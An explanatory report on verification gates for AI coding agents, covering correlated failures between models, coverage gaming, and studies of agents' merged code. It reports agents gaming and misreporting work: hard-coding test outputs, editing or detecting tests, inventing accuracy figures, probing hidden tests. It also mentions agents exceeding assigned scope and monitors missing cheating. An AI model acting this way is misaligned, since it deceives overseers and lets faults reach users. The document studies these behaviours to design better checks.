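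Of the 27 student programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Programs from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, so shared teaching doesn't fully explain the overlap. More than one student, for instance, made the mistake of checking only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

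In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 attempts produced a program that passed the acceptance tests.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
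| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 126 | 115 |

The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number. The similarity to the 3.6 in the shop example is a coincidence, because the ratio depends on how many programs the researchers compare. For the 13 Pascal programs alone, it was 155. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed on 419 inputs, so nearly all the joint failures came from the same inputs.

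Most of the faulty programs failed on the same piece of geometry. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle. Changing the programming language did not prevent this mistake.

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes among every set of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for sets of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst sets still failed on 419 inputs.

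The launch problem is only one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On average, 66 percent of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than independence would predict. For edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 72 percent did.

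A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. Even the best pair of models did not beat the strongest model alone.

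Some of this overlap occurs because certain tests are hard for every model, while the independence calculation treats all tests as equally hard. For a gate, that is a reason to take the result seriously, because the covariance measures shared difficulty. The overlap in failed tests can also understate how many mistakes the programs share. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw.

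### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Better models make fewer faults, but the coincident-failure ratio could still rise if their remaining faults become more alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 130 models to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. After this adjustment, more accurate models were still more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

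Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent. A reviewing model could be similarly lenient towards code from a related agent.

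Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where the strongest models' failures were less like those of other models, apparently because the strongest models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. Both results could be right because the methods differ, and a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. None of these studies tested the strongest coding agents of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the ratio is rising for them. Even if it is, the escape rate can fall as long as the agents' fault rate falls faster than the ratio rises.

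### What can restore independence

Different kinds of check can restore independence for different faults:

| Check | Faults it can catch independently | Faults it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Mistakes peculiar to the agent's model | Misreadings and habits that both models learned from similar data |
| A deterministic analyser (a tool that applies fixed rules to code) | Faults that its rules describe, such as some memory errors | Wrong business rules, and anything else its rules leave out |
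| A proof checker | Violations of the specification | Errors in the specification |
| A person who judges before seeing the agent's answer | Departures from what the person knows the customer wants | Cases that people also find hard |

Using a reviewing model from another company reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. Ghanem points out that two companies may train on the same public code, build on the same base model or use the same tools. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3 percent of missions. If their failures had been independent, the expected figure would have been 14.6 percent. The dependence was weaker between models from different vendors, but still strong.

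A reviewer's accuracy can matter as much as its independence. If two reviewers are wrong at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *c*, then:

rate at which both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *c* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two reviewers are each wrong 25 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong together 13 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this joint error rate to 11 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving one reviewer's error rate to 15 percent reduces the joint rate to 9 percent.

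*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when models are paired across families. Fifteen models judged whether statements were true, and the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 9.8 percent of the time when they came from the same family, and 8.9 percent of the time when they didn't. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Coming from a different family is therefore not enough reason to replace a good reviewing model with a weaker one.

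*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of vulnerabilities it tends to produce. It proposes requiring approval from several agents, possibly running on different models, before a change is accepted. Requiring unanimous approval is a better safeguard than a majority vote because a single objection brings in a person.

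In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A gate that sent a person every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have caught nearly all the wrong majority answers, although it might also have sent many correct ones.

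*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, without an external specification, a reviewing model can only check the code against itself. At the shop, the reviewing model should therefore receive the manager's original request, not just the agent's summary of it.

Deterministic analysers and proof checkers do not learn from the agent's training data, so they don't necessarily share its blind spots. But an independent check is of little use if it catches nothing. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined code that language models had written and a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. CodeQL, a deterministic analyser, found none of the 90 vulnerabilities. When asked to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, the models identified 70 of 89.

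A same-model review can therefore be useful when the reviewer knows what kind of fault to look for. The result doesn't show that the review was independent, because that would require comparing how often the models miss their own faults with how often they miss other faults. It also doesn't measure false alarms, since a reviewer that called all code vulnerable would have identified all 89.

Deterministic checks can also share mistakes with each other. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue with two supposedly separate checks that failed together because both imported the same definitions. This was a single incident, but shared definitions are easy to look for. If the shop's program and its tests both import the same wrong discount threshold, the tests will pass despite the error.

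The best check to add is strong where the agent is weak. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that diverse methods can reduce simultaneous failures. In the shop example, suppose the team reorganised its checks so that they missed 18 percent of faults on easy tasks but only 8 percent on hard ones. The average miss rate would still be 17 percent, but the escape rate would fall from 4.2 to 0.7 percent. The ratio would be about 0.6, which is better than independence.

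### Whether people are independent reviewers

People share blind spots too, as the students' programs showed. Ghanem accepts this but replies that a gate needs reviewers whose mistakes differ from the agent's, even if those mistakes resemble other people's. People and models learn from different data in different ways, so Ghanem expects a person's mistakes to overlap less with an agent's than another model's would. Ghanem cites research in which small alterations that reliably fooled machine classifiers affected people only under severe time pressure.

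That research did not involve code review, and the launch experiments suggest that people and agents make some closely related mistakes. The specification required programs to compare angles with a function of limited precision. Four students compared the cosines of the angles instead, and some forty years later, agents using a Gemini model compared the complementary angles. Both methods are valid in exact arithmetic but gave wrong results in borderline cases.

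A reviewer can also lose independence by seeing the agent's work before forming a judgement. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Other research found that people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to make their own judgement first. The shop's reviewer could write down the correct totals for several orders, including one of exactly 100 euros, before opening the agent's pull request. Ghanem presents the benefit of judging first as a hypothesis, which a team could test by randomly varying when reviewers see the agent's answer.

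### Measuring the ratio for a gate

A team can calculate the coincident-failure ratio by testing the checks on faults from two sources:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the agent's own faults / miss rate on faults planted independently of the agent

Suppose the shop's checks miss 60 of 200 faults that the agent made and 30 of 200 that engineers planted. The miss rates are 30 and 15 percent, so the ratio is 2, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 3.0. The team should double any miss rate it estimates from similar planted faults before using it in the escape-rate formula. With only 20 faults from each source and the same miss rates, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 7, so the result could not rule out independence.

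Collecting the agent's own faults is harder, because the team has to include those that passed every check. It could find some of these through thorough audits, later bug reports or comparison with a trusted program. The sample will still lack the faults that nobody discovers, which probably makes the ratio too low. Planting faults that are too easy to catch makes it too high, because the checks miss fewer of them.

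The ratio is meaningful only alongside the miss rate, because a low ratio may mean only that the check is weak. A check that misses every fault has a ratio of 1, the same as an excellent check that is independent of the agent. A check that misses half of the planted faults cannot have a ratio above 2, because it can miss at most all of the agent's faults.

Ghanem's wider concern is that one family of models may write software, defend it against attacks and test it for weaknesses. A fault would then get through if the same blind spot affected all three roles. No study has yet measured the ratio across all three. The existing evidence covers separately written programs, or models that judge one another's work. Measuring the ratio for each pair of roles would not show how often all three fail on the same fault, so researchers would have to follow the same set of faults through all three.

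## What happens when the agent can change the signal

A team can measure its miss rate carefully and still be wrong a month later, because the agent has been adding and editing tests the whole time. Suppose the shop's gate skips review wherever coverage is above 90 percent, and the discount function has no tests yet. Someone adds this one:

```python
def test_order_total():
    order_total([150], False)
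    order_total([50], False)
```

The test runs every statement and takes both branches, so the function's coverage rises from zero to 100 percent. But the test doesn't check the totals. All six mutants from the earlier example survive, so the mutation score stays at zero. The test can catch only faults that crash the program.

The test is harmless until a gate relies on it. If 10 percent of the agent's changes are faulty, the formula from Gopinath and colleagues suggests that 1.4 percent of the passing changes will be faulty at full coverage. But if all the tests are like this one and no fault causes a crash, the true figure is still 10 percent. If a fault costs 2,000 euros, the gate would then skip a 50-euro review that prevents 120 euros of harm on average.

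Tests can satisfy the coverage gate without checking the results. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can become unreliable once people target it.

This can happen in three ways. A team can inflate the metric to get its agent more autonomy. An agent can raise the metric because someone told it to, or because its training rewarded high scores. Or an agent trying to finish a task can alter the checks until its work passes. Locking the test files helps only with the last of these. None of the three requires bad intent. For example, if a developer asks for 90 percent coverage, adding the test above helps complete the task.

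### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can get a high score without changing the checks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

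The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. Large gaps were more common on large tasks, with the 90th percentile of the gap rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table instead. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions kept the table because its visible score was higher.

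Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues use the gap between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, which usually means getting a high score in a way that the task's author did not intend. This measure seems too broad, because an honest attempt at a hard task can leave the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. But a gate that relied on the visible tests would let the faults through whether or not the agent had been reward hacking.

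Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, may make deliberate shortcuts more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never loaded the statistical model R1-Zero was supposed to train. It submitted an empty model file and made up the accuracy figures.

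### Altering the checks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by giving agents tests that contradicted their task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a contradiction, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

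GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks from real software projects when the tests contained one wrong expected value, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that detected the test and returned whatever would pass, or created values that counted as equal to anything.

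Real tests can contradict a task too. If the shop raises its discount from 20 to 25 euros, an old test will still check that a 100-euro order costs 80. The agent should change that test, so a gate can't treat every test edit as cheating. But most tasks don't contradict their tests, so these cheating rates are not escape rates.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents cheated on tasks they could do honestly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier or suggested the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

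A second model can look for cheating, but it may miss a lot. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger projects. One agent escaped detection by explaining that its change preserved compatibility with older software. METR (2025) published hand-reviewed agent transcripts because it had lacked reliable examples for testing its monitors.

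### Instructions and access limits

METR tried several instructions meant to reduce cheating on a task where o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports rates of 80 percent with "Please do not cheat", 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so these differences could be due to chance.

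The strictest instructions from Zhong and colleagues worked better on contest problems, perhaps because they told the agent what to do instead of cheating. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person also helped. Thaman instead changed the environment by protecting the checks, verifying intermediate steps and limiting which files the agent could read.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
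|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for a person, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a person, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
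| Protected checks and limited file access | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The option to ask for a person helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so a team should test it with its own agent before relying on it.

### Whether newer models cheat less

The newest models from some companies cheat less than their predecessors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from an AI security company, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the December 2026 results:

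| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the differences between the best and worst models are far too large for this imprecision to explain.

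The improvement at OpenAI is recent. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI also tests whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the rate at which models did so fell from 48.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, to zero for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

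An agent that rarely cheats on easy tasks may cheat more on hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in none of its runs on Thaman's standard tasks but in 1.8 percent of runs on harder versions, and o3's rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude's increase alone could be due to chance, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier tasks, but honest work could never pass in their experiment, and the easier tasks may have been easier to cheat on.

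METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that require eight hours or more. A team that tests its agent only on small fixes could therefore underestimate how often the agent will cheat on a large project.

Some cheating on benchmarks would not put faults in the shop's code. Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, found that a stricter set-up lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark from 91.2 to 82.0 percent. The ordinary set-up had let agents find known fixes. Copying a known fix may be a good way to repair a program, even though it spoils a test of skill.

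### Tests that replace real components

Agents can also raise coverage without cheating, by writing tests that use mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a payment provider. It makes a test fast and repeatable, and it lets the team test a failed payment without involving a bank.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of other commits. The difference was smaller within individual repositories. In repositories where agents had made at least 50 commits, the medians were 36 and 28 percent. In those where agents had made between 10 and 49, they were 27 and 24 percent, a negligible difference.

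The study counted mocks but did not measure whether the tests caught faults. Agents may also have worked on features that needed more mocks. The result is a reason to look at what the tests exercise, but it doesn't show that agents use mocks to inflate coverage.

Suppose the shop's agent sends the payment provider an amount in euros, but the provider expects cents. A mock that accepts every payment lets the test run all the checkout code, so coverage is complete. The real provider would charge a 130-euro order as 1.30 euros. Mutation testing might not reveal the problem, because the test may expect the wrong amount too.

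A gate could measure coverage separately for tests that use the real component or the provider's test service. Those tests are slower and may fail when the service is down, so the team would probably run only a few of them on each change.

### Which signals are easiest to inflate

No study here compares the signals directly, but the work needed to inflate each one suggests a rough order, from easiest to hardest:

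| Signal | How an agent could raise it without catching more faults | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Type settings | Turn on strict checking and silence the errors with overrides | A few edits, plus a comment for each error |
| Coverage | Run the code without checking the results | Short tests that reach each branch |
| Specification written by the agent | Require something weak, such as that the total is a number | A short specification and an easy proof |
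| Mutation score | Copy the program's current outputs into the tests as expected results | Detailed tests and more computing time |
| Hidden tests | Obtain the tests or infer them from repeated failures | A leak, or many attempts with feedback |

The order depends on how the gate measures each signal. Agents already add `any` more often than people do, so a gate that counts overrides makes type settings harder to inflate. Combining measures helps when gaming one worsens another. For example, an agent can remove type errors by adding overrides, but that raises the override count. Specula, the system from Cheng and colleagues, checks its models against both recorded runs and invariants for the same reason.

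Copying current outputs into tests has some value because the tests will catch accidental changes later. But an agent will find it much harder to inflate its results against a specification it cannot change than against one it wrote.

Hidden tests are useful only while they stay hidden. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Even without a leak, an agent that can resubmit indefinitely learns something about the tests from each failure.

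### Protecting the checks

The simplest protection is to run the checks from a copy that the agent can't edit. This copy should include the settings that decide which tests run and which files count towards coverage. In Thaman's experiment, the agents' success rate barely changed in the stricter environment (82.8 percent, compared with 83.2 before). Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only prevented edits without the performance loss caused by hiding them. Some agents still wrote code to recognise particular tests.

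The main drawback of locked tests is that the agent cannot update them when the requirements change. A person can approve those updates, but there may be many. If half of the shop's 1,000 changes affect tests, roughly the share that Haque and colleagues found, and reviewing each test change costs 10 euros, approval costs 5,000 euros in total. This is still far less than the 50,000 euros for reviewing every change in full.

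The team could save more by letting the agent add tests freely and including them in the gate's calculations only after someone approves them. It should still require approval before the agent deletes a test or changes an expected result. These rules don't stop a team from padding its own metrics, so someone outside the team should control the gate's threshold and settings.

Another safeguard is to have someone else write tests from the requirements, without seeing the agent's code, and keep some of them hidden. The agent can use the visible tests while it works, and the gate can use the hidden ones. This takes a lot of work for large programs. Zhao and colleagues used an average of 93 hidden tests per task, and a team would have to update its tests whenever the requirements changed and replace any that leaked.

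Showing the agent more tests is not a reliable substitute for hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. For small problems, hidden tests may not be worth adding, because *EvilGenie* (2025) found that they added little to what a model judge could detect on contest problems.

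Random audits can catch both padding by the team and cheating by the agent. The team should choose which changes to audit only after the work is finished, so that neither developers nor agents can prepare for the audit. If auditors examine a share *a* of changes and notice a share *d* of the problems in them, the chance of discovering at least one of *k* padded changes is:

1 − (1 − *a* × *d*)ᵏ

If auditors check 5 percent of changes and notice 60 percent of the problems in them, the chance of catching at least one padded change is 46 percent when there are 20 and 95 percent when there are 100. At 150 euros per audit, this costs 7,500 euros for every 1,000 changes. Audits are therefore good at detecting repeated padding but will usually miss a single altered test. Planting faults in the code can expose weak tests sooner, because tests that check nothing will miss most of the faults even when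 coverage is high.

When an audit finds cheating, METR recommends fixing the loophole instead of training the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects. Such training could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. For example, the shop could reject tests that check nothing, then measure the miss rate again before relying on the gate.

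## How agents' work fares in more and less verifiable codebases

If the signals work, fewer of an agent's faults should escape in codebases where the signals are high. No published study appears to have measured this for real agents. Researchers have mostly followed agents' pull requests through public projects and recorded other outcomes:

| Outcome | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
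| Merged | The project accepted the change | Projects accept some faulty changes and turn down many sound ones |
| Passed tests | The change satisfied the tests someone had written | Tests miss faults and sometimes reject valid work |
| Reverted | Developers withdrew the change | They may have had another reason, or may repair a faulty change instead |
| Later fixed | Someone corrected the change | Faults that nobody notices never get a fix |
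| Harmful in production | The change hurt users or the business | The harm depends on how people use the code as well as on the fault |

None of the studies below measured harm in production. Even studies of similar outcomes count different things. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares several studies that tracked agents' code after it was merged. One counted any later change to a line, another counted any later commit to the file, and a third counted only verified fixes.

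### Which changes projects merge

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. Projects merged 71.5 percent of them. The unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15 percent lower odds of merging, and failed checks distinguished merged from unmerged pull requests better than size did.

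Many projects refuse to merge a change that fails a required check, so the link between passing checks and being merged partly reflects their own rules and is weaker support for gates than it seems. It also doesn't show how many of the changes that passed were faulty.

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available, and found that most had not been rejected for faults in the code. In 228 cases no person had meaningfully responded, and another 142 duplicated other work. Only 133 had a problem in the code, usually a failed build or test. Projects also merged a larger share of documentation changes (84 percent) than of bug fixes (64 percent), so a project could raise its merge rate by giving agents more documentation to write.

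Projects often accept agents' work with little scrutiny. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6 percent of the same requests. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that projects merged 57.7 percent of the accepted ones within six minutes. Acceptance also depends partly on a project's habits. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' attempts to make programs faster, projects that had merged at most 40 percent of earlier agent requests accepted 33 percent of these attempts, while projects that had merged over 90 percent accepted 84 percent.

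### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A stricter standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change that passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them.

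Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some only for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, so the gap is larger than the rate at which the tests missed faults. Others broke other code or failed to solve the issue, and a gate that relied on those tests would have let them through.

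The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The study had only three projects and four reviewers, too few to establish why. Still, the variation is a reason for a team to measure the gap in its own codebase instead of using another project's figure.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers could not use their projects' normal automated checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current agents may do better. Benchmark tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, developers write them to validate one particular change. In a small check by METR, this happened for one of 27 issues.

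### Reverts and fixes after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) estimated how often developers reverted merged pull requests within 90 days. The rate was 6.1 percent for pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 percent for those by people and 14.5 percent for those by Devin. The study searched the history of the file each pull request had changed most for commit messages that suggested a revert, so some of these commits may have undone other work.

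Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that might have fixed a merged change within 30 days. They used a language model, tested against human judgements, to decide which ones had. Of 4,505 merged pull requests from agents, 4.5 percent had a verified fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for people's pull requests in the same projects over the same period (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The fix rates for agents and people are both probably too low, because the method misses slow fixes and fixes made in other files.

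Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest fix rate (5.5 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for Devin). The studies used different samples of projects, and developers may have preferred to repair Codex's changes rather than revert them. Whatever the reason, a company that chose an agent by one of these measures could end up with one that does poorly on the other.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also tested whether four measures available at merge time predicted a later fix: review time, review activity, the number of commits and the amount of code rewritten after the first submission. Across all projects, these barely differed between requests that later needed a fix and those that did not. Within a project, however, a request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A gate could therefore send a change to a person when the agent has needed many attempts,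 even if the final version passes every check.

None of those four measures describes how strong the checks are. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) detected no difference between agent-supported and human requests in how much of the changed program code the tests ran, so coverage may not explain why agents' changes need more fixes. It also found that agent-supported requests added more tests but changed or deleted fewer existing ones. Agents may need explicit instructions to keep old tests up to date.

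*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) is the closest to a direct test of project signals. Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects for about a year. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the lines agents wrote and 2.7 percent of the lines people wrote.

Xia and Miller then asked why agents' code needed more maintenance than people's in some projects but not in others. Of six project characteristics, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link to this difference. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with about 6 percent more maintenance of agents' code relative to people's. This is a reason for caution about any gate that lets code through without review, although projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too.

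Testing showed no clear benefit. Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing went with more maintenance, but in their table, projects where tests made up more of the changed files had somewhat more maintenance, though the confidence interval also includes a reduction. This is weak evidence against tests as a signal, because the share of changed files that are tests is a poor guide to how many faults the tests catch. The maintenance measure also counted every later change to a line, even one that added a feature.

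Old tests were more informative in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), where agents made a series of changes to the same codebases. In 68 percent of 1,996 later tasks, the code inherited from earlier agents already failed some older tests. Agents rarely repaired these failures, and the failures also made the new task harder. In 619 tasks where the inherited code passed all the older tests, agents did about as well as when they started from developers' code. A team should therefore rerun all its old tests before each merge, to catch faults before the next agent inherits them.

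### Code quality and broken edits

Some companies sell scores for how easy code is to understand, and these could predict where agents will fail. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, CodeHealth, which rates code from 1 to 10 based on problems such as deeply nested logic. They asked models to improve the structure of Python programs without changing their behaviour, and counted an edit as broken if the program then failed its tests.

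| Model | Broken edits, score of 9 or more | Broken edits, score below 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The first five models, all medium-sized, broke healthier code significantly less often. The differences for the two Claude set-ups were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that code quality stops mattering for better models. Borg and colleagues tested these set-ups on 1,000 programs instead of 5,000, which made the estimates less precise. Claude Code broke healthier programs 27 percent less often than less healthy ones, a relative reduction similar to the 15 to 31 percent for the medium-sized models. It also made mostly cautious edits, such as renaming variables,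 which gave it fewer chances to break anything.

Predictions for individual programs were poor. Given one broken edit and one sound one, models that used the score, program length and a measure of the AI's confidence identified the broken one only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The programs were short entries from coding competitions, unlike most business software. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

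In the escape-rate formula, CodeHealth helps estimate the agent's fault rate but not the checks' miss rate, because this study counted an edit as broken only if it failed the tests. Cleaning up the shop's accounting scripts might reduce the agent's mistakes there, but the team would still have no tests to catch the rest.

### KubeStellar's experience

The developer of KubeStellar Console, a tool for managing groups of servers, believes that better checks made its agents useful. According to CNCF, the project progressed rapidly for two weeks, but then builds broke and design decisions were overwritten, and the developer was soon spending more time undoing changes than reviewing them. About four months after the start, the project had 63 automated workflows, 32 nightly test suites and 91 percent test coverage. Over 82 days, it accepted about 81 percent of pull requests.

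A test of a drag-and-drop feature almost undermined the system because a timing problem made it pass only about 85 percent of the time. Since test results controlled merging, it blocked good changes at random and let some weak ones through. The developer spent three days fixing it. A coverage figure would not have revealed the problem, so a gate should also measure how often a test gives different results for the same code.

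The overall acceptance rate hid large differences between categories of change. The project accepted 62 percent of accessibility changes but only 11 of 140 changes (8 percent) in a category called "operator". Project-wide coverage was the same for both, so it could not have predicted this difference. The system then stopped giving agents operator work, which was sensible but would raise the overall acceptance rate even if the agents' work did not improve.

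This is one project without a comparison, so it can't show that the checks caused the improvement. During the same months, the developer wrote a guide that covered about 90 percent of the reasons for rejecting changes, and also learned how to direct the agents. The developer says a better model was not responsible. A similar project with the same instructions but fewer tests would help separate these explanations. The account also has no count of faulty changes that passed every check, so we don't know how often the checks missed them.

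### A competition built for checking

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems worked without human help on software in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 and patched 43, or 68 percent of those planted. Ghanem reports that they also patched 11 of the 18 previously unknown flaws they discovered, and that the average cost was about $152 per task.

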